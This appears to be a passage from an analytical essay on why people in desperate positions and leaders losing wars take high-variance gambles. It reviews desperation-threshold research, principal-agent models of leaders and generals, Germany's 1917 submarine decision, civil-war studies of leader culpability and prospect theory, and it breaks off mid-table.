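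Houston and Rosenström also reject the common claim that low reserves are enough to justify a gamble. A hungry animal with a good food supply and hours of daylight left can expect to meet its needs safely. If the animal is only trying to avoid starvation, the danger of being eaten doesn't change its best choice, provided the danger is the same for every option. But if it could reproduce once it had enough energy, the same danger can make a gamble worthwhile even when its reserves are growing on average, because it may be eaten before it has stored enough.

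### Poverty and the desperation threshold

In *Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on risk taking*, De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2026) apply the same reasoning to people who cannot meet their basic needs. They argue that these needs are hard to meet partially. A tenant who can pay only 90 percent of the rent may still lose her home. People just above the "desperation threshold", the level of resources needed to meet basic needs, should therefore be especially cautious, and people below it should take risks they would otherwise refuse.

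People behave this way in laboratory games. *The desperation threshold* (Du Buisson de Courson, 2026) reviews nine papers in which participants tried to reach a target, usually a number of points they needed to earn money. They generally chose the safe option when it was enough to reach the target and the risky one otherwise. In the experiments reported in *Desperation and inequality increase stealing* (Radkani et al., 2023), players also stole more from one another when they were below the threshold. These games show that people understand the logic when someone gives them a clear target. The most a player could lose was a small bonus, so the results are much weaker evidence of what people do when their homes are at stake.

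De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, looked for the threshold in ordinary life. They used monthly surveys of 472 French and British adults, who made seven imaginary choices between a 50% chance of €800 and a guaranteed sum of €100 to €700. Someone €600 short of the rent might turn down a guaranteed €500, because only the gamble could cover the gap, while someone €300 short should take a guaranteed €400. Anyone who chose the gamble more than four times must have turned down a guaranteed sum larger than the gamble's average of €400.

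| | Never chose the gamble | Chose it more than four times |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 17.4% | 6.0% |
| Lowest 5% by income relative to essential costs | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| Lowest 5% by their own sense of security | 23.7% | 12.0% |

Extreme caution was more common than extreme risk-taking in every group, including the poorest. People who felt least secure were twice as likely as the whole sample to take bad gambles. For those with the least income relative to costs, the increase in risk-taking was small enough to be due to chance.

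The researchers had also predicted a V-shaped pattern, with risk-taking falling as resources fell and then rising again among the very poorest. They found it only when they used people's own sense of security and fitted two straight lines, with the turning point among the lowest 4 percent of answers. The pattern was not clear when they fitted a smooth curve or used the measure based on income and costs. People may know their own situation better than researchers can tell from income figures. But the researchers measured sense of security by asking people how likely they thought they were to become destitute or lose their home or job, so a general state of panic could have affected both their answers and their gambles. An earlier analysis of the same surveys found that people took fewer risks when their own income fell relative to essential costs.

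Evidence that doesn't come from surveys is also mixed. In twentieth-century Bangladesh and the nineteenth-century American South, farmers with medium-sized plots grew more of their own food, while those with the smallest and largest plots relied more on riskier cash crops. After a flood in Australia, homeowners who had lost property took more risk in a gambling task than neighbours just above the waterline. But some studies of disasters find that people become more cautious. One study found that people took more risk just before a monthly payment arrived, while another found no difference before and after payday.

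Du Buisson de Courson admits that this flexibility is a problem. A loss should make someone more cautious if it leaves her just above the threshold, but bolder if it takes her below it. If nobody knows where the threshold was, either result can seem to confirm the theory. He says the theory makes firmer predictions when people report whether they can meet their needs, and in experiments where the researcher sets the threshold.

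Wolff, Carbuccia and colleagues (2026), in *Living on the Edge*, surveyed 300 people in Britain and interviewed 14 people in France with very low incomes. Most of those just above the threshold put safety first. Risky or dishonest acts such as stealing appeared only in rare cases of severe hardship, when people had no outside help. Many participants had relied on other people or institutions when they ran short of money. Someone whose family would pay the rent is further from ruin than someone with the same bank balance and no such help, so she has less reason to gamble.

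## Why leaders and generals may prolong a losing war

A tenant who gambles for the rent bears the loss herself, but a leader who gambles on winning a war chooses for a whole country, and soldiers, civilians and taxpayers bear most of the loss. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, because the public (the principal) relies on a leader (the agent) who knows more than it does and may want something different. *War is Governance*, a law review article, describes similar conflicts of interest between governments and their commanders, and between the ranks of an army.

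If the public knew what the leader knew, it could easily solve the problem by keeping leaders who made sensible decisions and removing those who made foolish ones. But much of the evidence behind a decision to fight is secret or hard to judge, while everyone can see a defeat.

### Judging leaders by results

Downs and Rocke built their model on this difference in knowledge. As Goemans and Fey summarise it, the leader knows privately how a conflict is likely to turn out and whether he is adventurous or timid. The citizens know neither, so although they want to deter reckless interventions, they have to judge the leader by how the war went rather than by whether it looked wise beforehand.

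Suppose a leader values staying in office at 100, winning a war at another 50, and losing office at 0. He is considering a war he has a 40 percent chance of winning. If voters remove every leader who loses a war, the war is worth 0.4 × 150, or 60, and peace is worth 100, so he stays out. If voters instead forgive any leader who loses but settles promptly, the war is worth 60 plus 0.6 × 100, or 120, so he starts it.

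Now suppose a leader is already losing. Settling would cost the country 20. Fighting on offers a 10 percent chance of a victory that wipes out the loss and a 90 percent chance of a defeat that costs 50, so it costs the country 45 on average. A well-informed public would settle. The leader gets nothing from settling, because voters will remove him, and 0.1 × 150, or 15, from fighting on. (The prospect of this last gamble adds 9 to the value of the original war, which is still not enough to make him start it.)

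So the same rule deters bad wars and prolongs losing ones. Even a leader who went to war with good reason and an 80 percent chance of victory has the same incentive to fight on if unlucky. Downs and Rocke point out that the public may lose an effective leader under this rule.

### What happens to leaders who lose

The leader in this example fears only losing his job. Goemans (2000), in *Fighting for Survival*, also considers what happens to leaders after a war. They may stay in power, lose it, or lose it and then suffer exile, prison or death. If a modest defeat would lead to such punishment, a disastrous one would be no worse for the leader, even if it did far more harm to the country.

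Goemans expects leaders to prolong losing wars mainly in mixed regimes. His book *War and Punishment* (2000) describes these as governments of several competing groups that exclude much of the population from power. A dictator can usually repress discontent after a modest defeat, but has reason to settle before his internal enemies become strong enough to overthrow him. An elected leader can usually expect to retire safely. The leader of a mixed regime may be too weak to repress the people he has excluded, and they have no peaceful way to remove him.

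Suppose a leader can accept a modest defeat now or fight on, with a 20 percent chance of victory and an 80 percent chance of disaster. He values staying in office at 100, a safe retirement at 50 and punishment at 0.

| Leader | After a modest defeat | After a disaster | Value of settling | Value of fighting on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Keeps office | Punishment | 100 | 20 |
| Elected, at risk after a disaster | Safe retirement | Punishment | 50 | 20 |
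| Elected, safe whatever happens | Safe retirement | Safe retirement | 50 | 60 |
| Mixed regime | Punishment | Punishment | 0 | 20 |

If an elected leader will lose office but retire safely after any defeat, a disaster is no worse for him than a modest defeat, and he gambles just as the leader in Downs and Rocke's model does. Goemans's expectation that democracies will settle therefore holds only if a modest defeat leaves their leaders with something that a disaster would take away. *War and Punishment* suggests that they withdraw to appease the public, which implies some chance of staying in office. In the example, a 30 percent chance would be enough, since settling would then be worth 65.

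The leader of a mixed regime might try to placate the people he has excluded. Goemans and Fey note that a government willing to share power can reward them with political reform, as Britain did when it more than doubled its electorate in 1918. One that refuses has to reward them with the gains of war, so even a modest defeat is dangerous.

Another way out is a promise of safe exile. If exile is worth as much as safe retirement, the mixed-regime leader in the table should settle as long as he thinks the promise has a better than 40 percent chance of being kept. He may well doubt that, since his enemies will have little reason to keep their word once he has given up power.

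Prorok (2013), writing about civil wars, argues that the incentive to fight on applies to leaders whom their supporters and opponents hold responsible for the war. A successor who did not start the war can more easily blame someone else for losing it. If this is right, replacing a leader during a losing war may help to end it, even if the successor has no better judgment.

### The chance of staying in office

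Goemans and Fey write the leader's problem as a formula. Let *x* be the outcome of the war, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and let *n* be the number of people in the selectorate. Each of them supports the leader with probability *s*(*x*), which rises as the outcome improves. The leader needs the support of more than half.

On average, *n* × *s*(*x*) people will support the leader. The actual number varies around this average in roughly a bell curve, and Goemans and Fey take the standard deviation to be √*n*. The leader's chance of survival is the share of the curve that lies above *n*/2:

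chance of survival = 1 − Φ((*n*/2 − *n* × *s*(*x*)) ÷ √*n*)

Dividing through by √*n*, and using the fact that a bell curve is symmetrical, gives

chance of survival = Φ(√*n* × (*s*(*x*) − 1/2))

In a selectorate of 100 people where *s*(*x*) equals *x*, an outcome of 0.4 means each person supports the leader with probability 0.4, and the leader survives with probability Φ(−1), or 16 percent. An even gamble between 0.2 and 0.6 has the same average outcome but raises the chance of survival to 42 percent, because the leader is almost certain to fall at 0.2 but has an 84 percent chance of surviving at 0.6.

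A leader who expects 0.6 should refuse a gamble of the same size, because an even chance of 0.4 or 0.8 would cut the probability of survival from 84 to 58 percent. Reaching 0.8 would add 16 percentage points, but falling to 0.4 would take away 68.

These percentages are less reliable than the pattern. If people decide independently, the standard deviation is only about half of √*n*. Using that value would lower the chance at 0.4 to about 2 percent and raise the chance with the gamble to 49 percent, which makes gambling look better still. But people in a selectorate hear the same news and talk to one another, so their opinions tend to move together. This makes the number of supporters harder to predict and reduces the advantage of gambling.

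The leader who expects 0.4 can do better with a larger gamble. Goemans and Fey show that leaders never need a gamble with more than two possible outcomes, and explain how to find the best gamble. For this leader, it is a 62 percent chance of about 0.65 and a 38 percent chance of 0, which gives a 57 percent chance of staying in office. The leader accepts the risk of total defeat because the model treats losing office as equally bad at 0.3 and at 0. This assumption is close to Goemans's description of mixed regimes. If total defeat meant execution and a modest defeat meant retirement, the leader might prefer a smaller gamble or none. Goemans and Fey suggest adding such differences to the model.

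A larger selectorate makes the curve steeper. With 10,000 people instead of 100, a leader who expects 0.4 is almost certain to fall without a gamble, and one who expects 0.6 is almost safe. Goemans and Fey therefore suspect that leaders who answer to more people are more reckless when losing and more cautious when winning. This seems to conflict with Goemans's view that democracies settle. Both could be right if elected leaders feel more threatened with losing office but have less to fear from losing it.

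### War without secrets

The other side could offer a losing leader better terms instead of letting the leader gamble. Theories of war usually attribute the failure to settle to one side hiding its strength, or to neither side trusting the other to keep a treaty. In Goemans and Fey's model, the leaders may fight even though both know how the war is going on average and any settlement they accept is final.

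Suppose the losing leader expects 0.4 and the winning leader gets the remaining 0.6. The winner can offer a settlement. If the loser rejects it, he chooses the gamble that is best for him. Each side has a selectorate of 100, and the winner's supporters back him with a probability equal to his share. The table applies the model to a loser whose supporters are hard to please, with *s*(*x*) = 0.8*x*, and one whose supporters are easier to please, with *s*(*x*) = 1.2*x*.

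| | Loser's supporters hard to please | Loser's supporters easier to please |
|---|---|---|
| Loser's chance of survival at 0.4 | 4% | 42% |
| Loser's chance with his best gamble | 46% | 69% |
| Smallest settlement the loser would accept | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Winner's chance if he concedes that much | 13% | 66% |
| Winner's chance if the loser gambles | 50% | 52% |
| Result | War | Settlement |

If the loser's supporters are hard to please, the winner would have to give him 61% of what they are fighting over. The winner's own supporters would probably remove him for that, so he is better off letting his enemy gamble. If the loser's supporters are easier to please, a small concession is enough to end the war. Goemans and Fey prove a general result for large selectorates. When the winning side makes the offer, war continues if the outcome matters more to the loser's selectorate than to the winner's,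 and the leaders settle if it matters less.

A losing leader's supporters might be better off if they could promise to keep him if he accepts a modest defeat. But once the defeat has happened, they have no reason to keep him, so he can't trust such a promise. The war is therefore caused by a lack of credible promises between a leader and his own supporters rather than between two countries.

The model lets leaders choose any gamble with the right average, but a real general may have no plan that offers a 62 percent chance of rescue. It also lets only one side make an offer, and if that is the losing side, no settlement in the model ever prevents the gamble. Goemans and Fey expect their main findings to hold under more realistic bargaining, but they do not prove it. They also assume that fighting costs nothing, which matters less because a leader who strictly prefers the gamble would still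 choose it at some cost.

### What generals stand to lose

Generals seldom decide whether a war continues, but they strongly influence how boldly an army fights. Their command and reputation are at stake. Drake (2025), a US Marine Corps colonel, argues in *Military Bureaucracy and Decision-Making* that officers at every level mostly try to raise their status and protect their reputation. He describes status as how important other people think you are and reputation as how good they think you are.

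These motives usually favour caution. A good reputation takes years to build and one failure can ruin it, so a risky operation threatens it much as a reckless loan threatens a bank's charter value. *Risk Friction* (2017), from the American think tank CNAS, reports that civilian leaders of both parties had often accused the military of being too cautious or of overstating the forces it needed. This is consistent with Drake's argument, although the commanders may simply have been right about how many troops they needed.

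Reputation can also push a general to attack, depending on what he is famous for. In 1918 Ferdinand Foch, who had made his name lecturing on the offensive, kept pressing the French army to attack, while Philippe Pétain, whom the public admired for saving lives at Verdun, resisted. Drake also cites a historian's suggestion that Douglas Haig, the British commander, wanted to fight around Ypres partly because he had made his reputation there in 1914. Drake thinks the town had almost no military value by then. He concedes that his examples illustrate the argument without proving it, and that many have other explanations.

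Ambition can lead to a reckless campaign even when the side launching it is not losing. Drake blames an advance on Baghdad, which ended in 1916 with the surrender of more than 13,000 troops, on two British generals' desire for personal status and the Indian government's desire for prestige. The generals had extended the campaign after early successes, so it was not originally a gamble for resurrection.

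*Rulers and Generals* (Kedziora and Stone, 2009) explains more exactly when a general will gamble. In its model, a competent general can tell whether conditions favour an attack, while an incompetent one has to guess. The ruler cannot see the conditions or tell which kind of general he has. After the first round of fighting, he keeps or replaces the general.

If the general stays on the defensive, the ruler learns nothing new about him, so he keeps his command if the ruler already rates him above the replacement and loses it if the ruler rates him below. A general with a low rating can save himself only with a victory. If dismissal brings severe punishment, a highly rated general may refuse to attack even when conditions are good, and a poorly rated one may attack even when they are bad. If dismissal brings only retirement, a general who cares about the war can follow his own judgement, because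 he would rather lose his command than lose a battle needlessly.

Harsh punishment therefore encourages caution only in generals who can keep their command by being cautious. Charter value likewise restrained a weak bank only if the regulator would let it stay open. Kedziora and Stone add that each defeat lowers the ruler's opinion of his general. An unlucky general may then take worse risks and lose again.

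Kedziora and Stone's examples from the Second World War support this only in part. Hitler imprisoned one general, Hans von Sponeck, after a failed attack and later had him executed, so his commanders had good reason to fear failure. But at Moscow and again at Stalingrad, it was mostly the generals who wanted to retreat and Hitler who forbade it, so they were taking risks on his orders rather than to save themselves. Kedziora and Stone acknowledge that Erwin Rommel is a striking counterexample, because he took extraordinary risks although Hitler thought highly of him. British generals were punished lightly, but this did not always leave them free to use their judgement. Archibald Wavell warned that his tanks were at a disadvantage in Libya, attacked in June 1941 after much pressure from Churchill, and lost his command when the attack failed.

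A leader who wants to gamble needs the army to carry out the plan, and Drake describes how subordinates can withhold, reinterpret or evade orders. In June 1918 Pétain told Foch that he would not pass one of Foch's notes on to his armies. French units in 1915 often treated an order to attack as an order to do whatever they thought feasible. Some American patrols in Vietnam walked a short way beyond their lines and sat until it was time to go back. These soldiers had little to gain from the risks their commanders wanted them to take, and could have died taking them.

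## What the record of wars shows

In January 1917 Germany's leaders decided to let submarines sink merchant ships around Britain without warning, including neutral ships, even though they expected this to bring the United States into the war against them. Goemans and Fey chose this decision to illustrate their model of a losing leader because it arguably had a decisive influence on history.

### Germany's choice in the winter of 1916–17

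By November 1914, Germany's leaders had concluded that they could not win while Britain, France and Russia held together. By the end of 1916 they also thought time was running out. Erich Ludendorff, who directed the army with Paul von Hindenburg, later wrote that defeat had seemed inevitable if the war went on. A diplomat summarising the German arguments for Austria-Hungary's foreign minister reported that the two allies would have no prospect of success after 1917.

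A negotiated peace looked no better. On December 18, 1916, President Woodrow Wilson asked both sides to state their terms. David Lloyd George, the new British prime minister, replied the next day that he wanted full reparation and an end to Prussia's "military caste". British leaders knew Germany would refuse, but they were confident of winning eventually. They did not soften their terms when the cabinet learned on December 28 that Germany would probably begin unrestricted submarine warfare in the spring.

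Germany's ruling elite also feared what a poor peace would do at home. The Social Democrats were already the largest party in parliament, with 110 seats, and conservatives did not want to share power with them. Conservatives hoped instead to reward workers for their sacrifices with conquered land, and to make the enemy pay for the war. By the summer of 1916 the interior ministries were helping to plan German settlements in Courland, on the Baltic coast. Generals, industrialists and intellectuals warned that a peace that gave people nothing but higher taxes would bring down the monarchy.

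Nobody could be sure that the United States would stay out of the war, and Germany's ambassador in Washington warned repeatedly that it would not. Karl Helfferich, the interior minister, had predicted in August 1916 that the submarine campaign would end in catastrophe, because Germany had no answer to American intervention. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long called it an all-or-nothing gamble with Germany's existence as a great power. When the army and navy chiefs met on January 8, 1917, Hindenburg summed up their position: "We count upon war with America and have taken all precautions."

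In a memorandum of December 22, 1916, Henning von Holtzendorff, the chief of the German naval staff, calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within five months. The navy told Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg that it might not crush Britain, but could weaken it enough to bring it to the conference table before American help arrived. When he asked where Germany would be if the admirals were wrong, they asked where it would be by autumn if it had not used its submarines and had to beg for peace.

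Bethmann Hollweg dropped his opposition to the campaign. A member of parliament had written in his diary on December 20 that the chancellor would lose his post if he didn't. The emperor and his advisers approved the campaign on January 9, and it began on February 1. The United States declared war in April.

### Desperation or a reasonable bet

The admirals answered Bethmann Hollweg by arguing that every other course would fail, without defending the odds of their own. That is close to a definition of gambling for resurrection. Arthur Zimmermann, the foreign secretary, reasoned the same way, saying he would be the first to reject submarine warfare if someone showed him another way to a reasonable peace.

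Germany had begun unrestricted submarine campaigns in February 1915 and March 1916, and had backed down both times when neutral countries protested, above all the United States. In 1917 it began a third and accepted war with the United States. Goemans and Fey use this history to reject the idea that Germany was trying to show its resolve, since Britain could hardly learn much from a third campaign. The history also fits their account, because Germany's leaders had become more pessimistic by 1917. But the navy also had many more submarines than in 1915, so the campaign had a better chance of working.

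But Germany's leaders may simply have thought the odds were acceptable. Suppose a good peace was worth 100 to Germany, a poor peace 40 and total defeat nothing. The country should then have risked the campaign, rather than accept a poor peace, only if the chance of success was at least 40 percent. Leaders who expected to lose everything in a poor peace should have risked it at any chance at all. Their fear of revolution is needed to explain the decision if they put the chance at 20 percent, but not if they believed the admirals and put it at 60 percent, because the campaign was then a sensible choice for the country too.

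None of the leaders whom Goemans and Fey quote gave a probability. Ludendorff said he did not expect submarines to bring Britain to its knees, despite the navy's promises, but he did expect them to make Britain willing to accept a "sensible peace". He sounds guardedly optimistic rather than hopeless. Bethmann Hollweg thought nobody could prove either that the submarine campaign would succeed or that it would fail. Goemans and Fey argue that the campaign widened the range of possible outcomes without improving the average. They have good evidence for the wider range, since the leaders foresaw both a negotiated peace and ruin, but much weaker evidence about the average.

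Much of the testimony also comes from memoirs that Ludendorff, Bethmann Hollweg and Austria-Hungary's foreign minister published between 1919 and 1921. They had helped to lose the war, so they had a strong motive to say there had been no alternative. Hindenburg's summary of the January 8 meeting is better evidence because it dates from before the decision. It shows that the commanders expected to fight the United States, but not how likely they thought they were to win.

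Another possible explanation is that Germany wanted better terms because it did not trust its enemies to keep a settlement. Goemans and Fey reply that nothing had recently made its enemies' promises less believable. They add that Germany's new demands would mostly have enriched Germans rather than protected them from another attack. Bethmann Hollweg was willing to restore Belgium, under conditions, in return for Germany's colonies, although the army objected and a restored Belgium would have made Germany harder to defend. A government preoccupied with the next war would probably have wanted the opposite trade. The argument is persuasive, although Germany also asked for a more defensible border with Russia.

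Their account of who threatened Germany's leaders is less secure. In the model, a leader's own supporters remove him after a poor result. But Lloyd George was demanding the removal of the military elite as a condition of peace, so that elite had reason to gamble regardless of what German workers might do. This would still have been gambling for resurrection, but the remedy would be different, because Britain could have removed this threat by changing its demands, whereas it could do little about the elite's fear of its own people.

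The two sides may also have disagreed about the submarines. Britain's leaders knew about the danger and still expected to win, while Germany's hoped the submarines would force Britain to negotiate. If so, they kept fighting partly for the usual reason, that each side rated its own chances higher than its opponent did. Goemans and Fey's model excludes this explanation because it assumes that both leaders agree on how the war is going.

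Germany's forecast of certain defeat may have been wrong. The tsar fell in March 1917, about six weeks after the submarine campaign began, and Russia left the war a year later. If Germany had waited, it might have faced only Britain and France in the west, with no American army on the way. Its leaders could not have known that the revolution was coming, but they treated a bad position as hopeless.

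### Ludendorff's offensive in 1918

Russia's collapse let Ludendorff move divisions to France, where he attacked on March 21, 1918, hoping to win before American troops arrived in large numbers. He could instead have stayed on the defensive while the government sought peace terms. The offensive took more ground than either side had gained in the west for years, but it did not break the Allied armies, and Germany could not replace the men it lost. The Allies counter-attacked in July. By the time the fighting stopped in November, the emperor had fled to the Netherlands.

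People often describe Germany's offensive of March 1918 as a last gamble, and in one sense it was, because American entry was shifting the balance of forces, as Ludendorff had predicted before the submarine campaign. But a general with no fear for himself might have attacked too. Germany's army was as strong in March as it was ever going to be, so an early attack may have offered the best average result as well as the widest range of results. The declining state in Powell's model also fights because it expects to be weaker later.

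Ludendorff also doesn't fit Kedziora and Stone's picture of a general who attacks because his ruler is about to dismiss him. He dominated the government, and nobody could have dismissed him in the spring of 1918. His later attacks look more desperate than the first. After the first offensive failed to win the war, he launched four more, each with a more exhausted army. He might have been gambling for resurrection, or he might have been unable to accept what he had already lost.

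### What defeat does to leaders

A single decision can fit several explanations, so researchers have also looked for patterns across many leaders. They began by assuming that some leaders have far more to fear from defeat than others.

*Which Way Out?* (Goemans, 2008) tracks 2,130 leaders in 164 countries between 1919 and 2003 and records what happened to them in the year after they left office. Of those who left under the normal rules, for example by losing an election, 8 percent suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80 percent of those removed by coups, revolts, assassins or foreign armies. About 41 percent of this second group went into exile, 22 percent went to prison and 18 percent died.

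Defeat in war made a leader's removal by force more likely but had no clear effect on removal by normal means. Chiozza and Goemans (2011) estimate in *Leaders and International Conflict* that defeat multiplied the risk of forcible removal by about 16, whether the economy was growing or shrinking. These estimates are imprecise because few leaders lose wars, but even the low end of the plausible range is more than a fourfold increase.

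This supports the theory's premise but does not show that anyone gambles. A leader who fears a coup after a defeat has a reason to avoid defeat, but he can often do so by settling early. Draws had no clear effect on either kind of removal in Goemans's data, so a losing leader who could get a draw should usually have taken it. A leader has an incentive to gamble only when he cannot get a draw and a modest defeat would be about as dangerous for him as a disastrous one.

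Goemans had found in 2000 that this was true only of mixed regimes. He used the finding to explain why Germany and Russia fought on for years in the First World War after their leaders realised they were losing. He argued that the risk of losing office could not explain this by itself, but that what was likely to happen to the leaders afterwards could. The argument fits those two governments well, but he developed it in most detail from the First World War, so it also needs to hold for other wars.

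### Leaders who fear a coup

Chiozza and Goemans tested a related prediction on leaders who were not yet at war. They used factors such as age, time in office, the economy and civil war to estimate each leader's risk of removal. Then they examined whether leaders at greater risk started more international conflicts.

In the study, leaders at higher risk of forcible removal started more conflicts, and those at higher risk of normal removal started fewer. The estimate for forcible removal was 0.41 (95 percent confidence interval 0.02 to 1.21) and the estimate for normal removal was −2.10 (−2.83 to −1.81), where zero means no relationship. The evidence that ordinary political trouble makes leaders cautious is therefore much firmer than the evidence that fear of a coup makes them aggressive.

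If any threat to a leader's job encouraged gambling, both groups should have started more conflicts. An unpopular prime minister who expects a comfortable retirement apparently behaves differently from a dictator who expects to be executed. This difference is a problem for models in which leaders care only about losing office, including Goemans's own model with Fey. It fits his earlier argument about punishment better.

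It is less clear that the conflicts helped leaders stay in power. In the simpler models, leaders who had started a conflict faced a lower risk of forcible removal. But in the models that allow conflict and the risk of removal to affect each other, leaders who were more prone to start conflicts faced a higher risk. The second result might mean that starting a conflict to avoid a coup often fails, or that the models do not fully separate cause from effect.

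A leader can also benefit from a war without gambling on its outcome. Goemans describes how Idi Amin, the ruler of Uganda, purged his inner circle in 1978 and provoked a revolt in two army regiments. Survivors fled into Tanzania, and Amin sent troops after them, which started a war. Tanzanian soldiers later found the bodies of 120 Ugandans in an area where no Tanzanian had fought, and concluded that Amin's men had executed mutineers and tried to pass them off as battle deaths. The war gave Amin a chance to get rid of dangerous soldiers and let others loot. Neither benefit required a high-variance plan, although the war went badly for him and he lost power in 1979.

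*Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (Debs and Goemans, 2010) combines the two parts of the argument. In its model, leaders make concessions more readily when the outcome of a dispute has little effect on their hold on office, and when losing office would do them little harm. Debs and Goemans report that the model predicts which kinds of non-democratic government get involved in wars. Like the study of leaders at risk of a coup, the paper is more relevant to why wars happen than to why losing leaders continue them.

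### Leaders who are responsible for the war

Leaders in the same political system can face different risks, depending on whether people blame them for the war. *The Decider's Dilemma* (Croco, 2011) counts a leader as culpable if he was in office when the war began, or if he took over during it and had a political connection to a culpable predecessor. Croco found that people at home were willing to punish culpable leaders who lost but spared other leaders who lost. *Peace at What Price?* (Croco, 2015) uses this distinction to explain why some leaders stay in wars they are unlikely to win.

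Croco also found that culpable leaders were more likely to achieve favourable outcomes. This fits poorly with the theory that they gamble, because leaders who accepted worse odds for a chance at a large win should have had more disasters as well as more victories. Culpable leaders may have done better because they tried harder or held out for better terms. It may also be that many of them had chosen wars they expected to win, while some of their successors inherited wars that were already going badly.

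Civil wars provide a more direct test because they offer many more leaders on both sides. In *Leader Incentives and the Termination of Civil War*, Prorok (2013) randomly sampled civil wars from around the world between 1980 and 2010. She paired each government with the rebel group it was fighting and recorded for each year whether their leaders were culpable. The table gives her estimates for an otherwise typical conflict. The last column converts the yearly chance into an average wait, assuming that chance stays constant.

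| Culpable leaders in the pair | Years of conflict in the data | Chance that the war ends in a given year | Average wait for it to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 49 | 14.3% | 7 years |
| One | 349 | 7.3% | 14 years |
| Both | 640 | 4.8% | 21 years |

These differences are large, but the first row is based on only 49 of the 1,038 years of conflict, so a few wars that ended quickly could change it a lot. The difference between one culpable leader and two might also be due to chance.

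Prorok then compared the 207 leaders who were in power when their wars ended. She estimates that culpable leaders had a 15 percent chance of making concessions on the central issues, compared with 61 percent for leaders who were not culpable. Culpable leaders had a 68 percent chance of what she calls an extreme outcome, compared with 19 percent for the rest. Extreme outcomes include both victories and defeats, so this result is closer to the pattern that gambling should produce.

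However, her main measure counts both major and total victories as extreme, but only total defeats. By that definition, 93 leaders had extreme outcomes, and 67 of them had won. So the result might mostly reflect victories, as Croco's findings would suggest. Prorok reports that her conclusions held when she counted only total victories and total defeats, and again when she added major defeats. Those checks make the result more convincing, although one side's total victory is often the other's total defeat, so the 207 leaders are not 207 independent pieces of evidence.

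The findings about concessions and extreme outcomes are partly the same finding, because a war that does not end in compromise must end some other way, most obviously in victory for one side. A leader who refuses all concessions is therefore more likely to end up with an extreme outcome, even if he never tries anything riskier on the battlefield.

### Stubborn leaders and frightened ones

Leaders who begin wars differ from their successors in more than their culpability. The founder of a rebel movement may care more about its cause than his successors do, and may have become its leader because he would not compromise. A group tired of fighting may also choose a new leader to make peace. In both cases the war would be more likely to end under a leader who was not culpable, but fear of punishment would not be the reason. Prorok tests for some of these problems, partly by comparing culpable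 leaders with similar leaders who were not culpable. This comparison cannot remove unmeasured differences, such as how strongly a leader believed in the war.

Her definition adds to the difficulty when a single strongman runs a government or rebel group. Any successor counts as not culpable, even one who held a senior position from the beginning. This is reasonable, because people probably blame the strongman. But it means that peace after his death counts in favour of the theory even if it came because the group fell apart without him, and not because his successors felt free of blame.

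Jonas Savimbi led the Angolan rebel movement UNITA through three major failed attempts at peace, in 1989, 1991 and 1994. Government troops killed him in February 2002, and his successors signed a ceasefire about six weeks later. Prorok argues that Savimbi's vulnerability to punishment by the government and by rivals inside UNITA did much to undermine the earlier settlements. That may well be right, but Savimbi also wanted to rule Angola. By 2002 UNITA was also close to military defeat, so its new leaders had less bargaining power than he had in the earlier talks.

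A better test would compare leaders who were equally responsible for their wars but had different reasons to fear punishment. *Led Astray* (Prorok 2018) comes closer to this test, using data on all the rebel and state leaders involved in civil conflicts between 1980 and 2011. Wars were less likely to end under leaders responsible for them, and Prorok reports support for the prediction that this effect is strongest when those leaders are highly vulnerable to punishment. Stubbornness alone would not obviously explain why vulnerability strengthens the effect, though it could if stubborn leaders make more enemies and so become more vulnerable.

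### Longer wars and riskier wars

Even if fear of punishment prolongs wars, the leaders who fear it may not be taking more risk. A leader who expects to be shot after a settlement might order a desperate offensive, or he might retreat to the hills and fight as little as possible for ten years. Both choices prolong the war, but only the offensive clearly increases the variance of the outcome. Retreat postpones ruin, though it could also be a gamble if the leader is waiting for an unlikely rescue, such as the fall of the enemy government. We could not infer that from the length of the war.

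Researchers know which alternatives Germany's leaders debated in 1917, but they seldom know which plans a rebel leader rejected. Statistical studies therefore use data on how long wars lasted, how they ended and who was in charge to infer what leaders chose. These studies provide decent evidence that leaders with more to lose from a settlement are slower to settle. They provide much less evidence on whether those leaders choose plans with a wider spread of outcomes, and almost none on whether those plans have worse outcomes on average.

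Some leaders also find a way out without gambling. Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) studied changes of foreign minister during wars between states and found that wars ending in defeat were shorter when the minister changed. The researchers suggest that a leader can shift the blame for conceding to a minister, and so does not always have to fight on to avoid punishment. If this works, it separates the decision to stop the war from responsibility for starting it, as a change of leader does.

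A new minister may be a sign that the war is ending rather than a cause, because a leader who has already decided to make peace may dismiss a minister who objects. Quiroz Flores and colleagues also tested only whether the wars became shorter. They did not test whether the leaders suffered less for losing them, which would matter to a culpable leader deciding whether to replace a minister.

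## Prospect theory and risk seeking over losses

Most theories of losing wars assume that a leader fights on because it improves his chance of keeping office or staying alive. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, allows for another reason. People who see themselves as losing may take a risk because they are unwilling to accept the loss, even if nobody will punish them for it.

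In one question from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, people chose between a certain loss of 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000. Although the gamble loses 3,200 on average, 92 percent chose it. When the same sums were gains, 80 percent chose the certain 3,000.

### How the theory values a gamble

The theory holds that people judge an outcome by its distance from a reference point, the outcome against which they count results as gains or losses. The reference point is often the status quo, but it can also be what someone expected or hoped for. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated how much gains and losses of different sizes matter to people. With their median figures,

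value of gaining *x* = *x*^0.88

value of losing *x* = −2.25 × *x*^0.88

The exponent is below 1 because people become less sensitive to further gains or losses as they move away from the reference point. Losing 200 instead of 100 matters more to them than losing 1,200 instead of 1,100. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, so a loss counts for more than twice as much as an equal gain.

People also misjudge how much weight to give to probabilities. For a loss with probability *p*, the weight is

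*w*(*p*) = *p*^δ ÷ (*p*^δ + (1 − *p*)^δ)^(1/δ)

where δ is 0.69. (For gains it is 0.61.) A 10 percent chance of a loss gets a weight of about 17 percent, and a 90 percent chance gets about 77 percent. To value a gamble with a single possible loss, multiply the value of the loss by its weight.

In each of these two choices, both options lose the same amount on average. The last column leaves out the factor of 2.25, which multiplies every loss equally and so doesn't affect which option has the higher value.

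| Option | Weight | Loss to the power 0.88 | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
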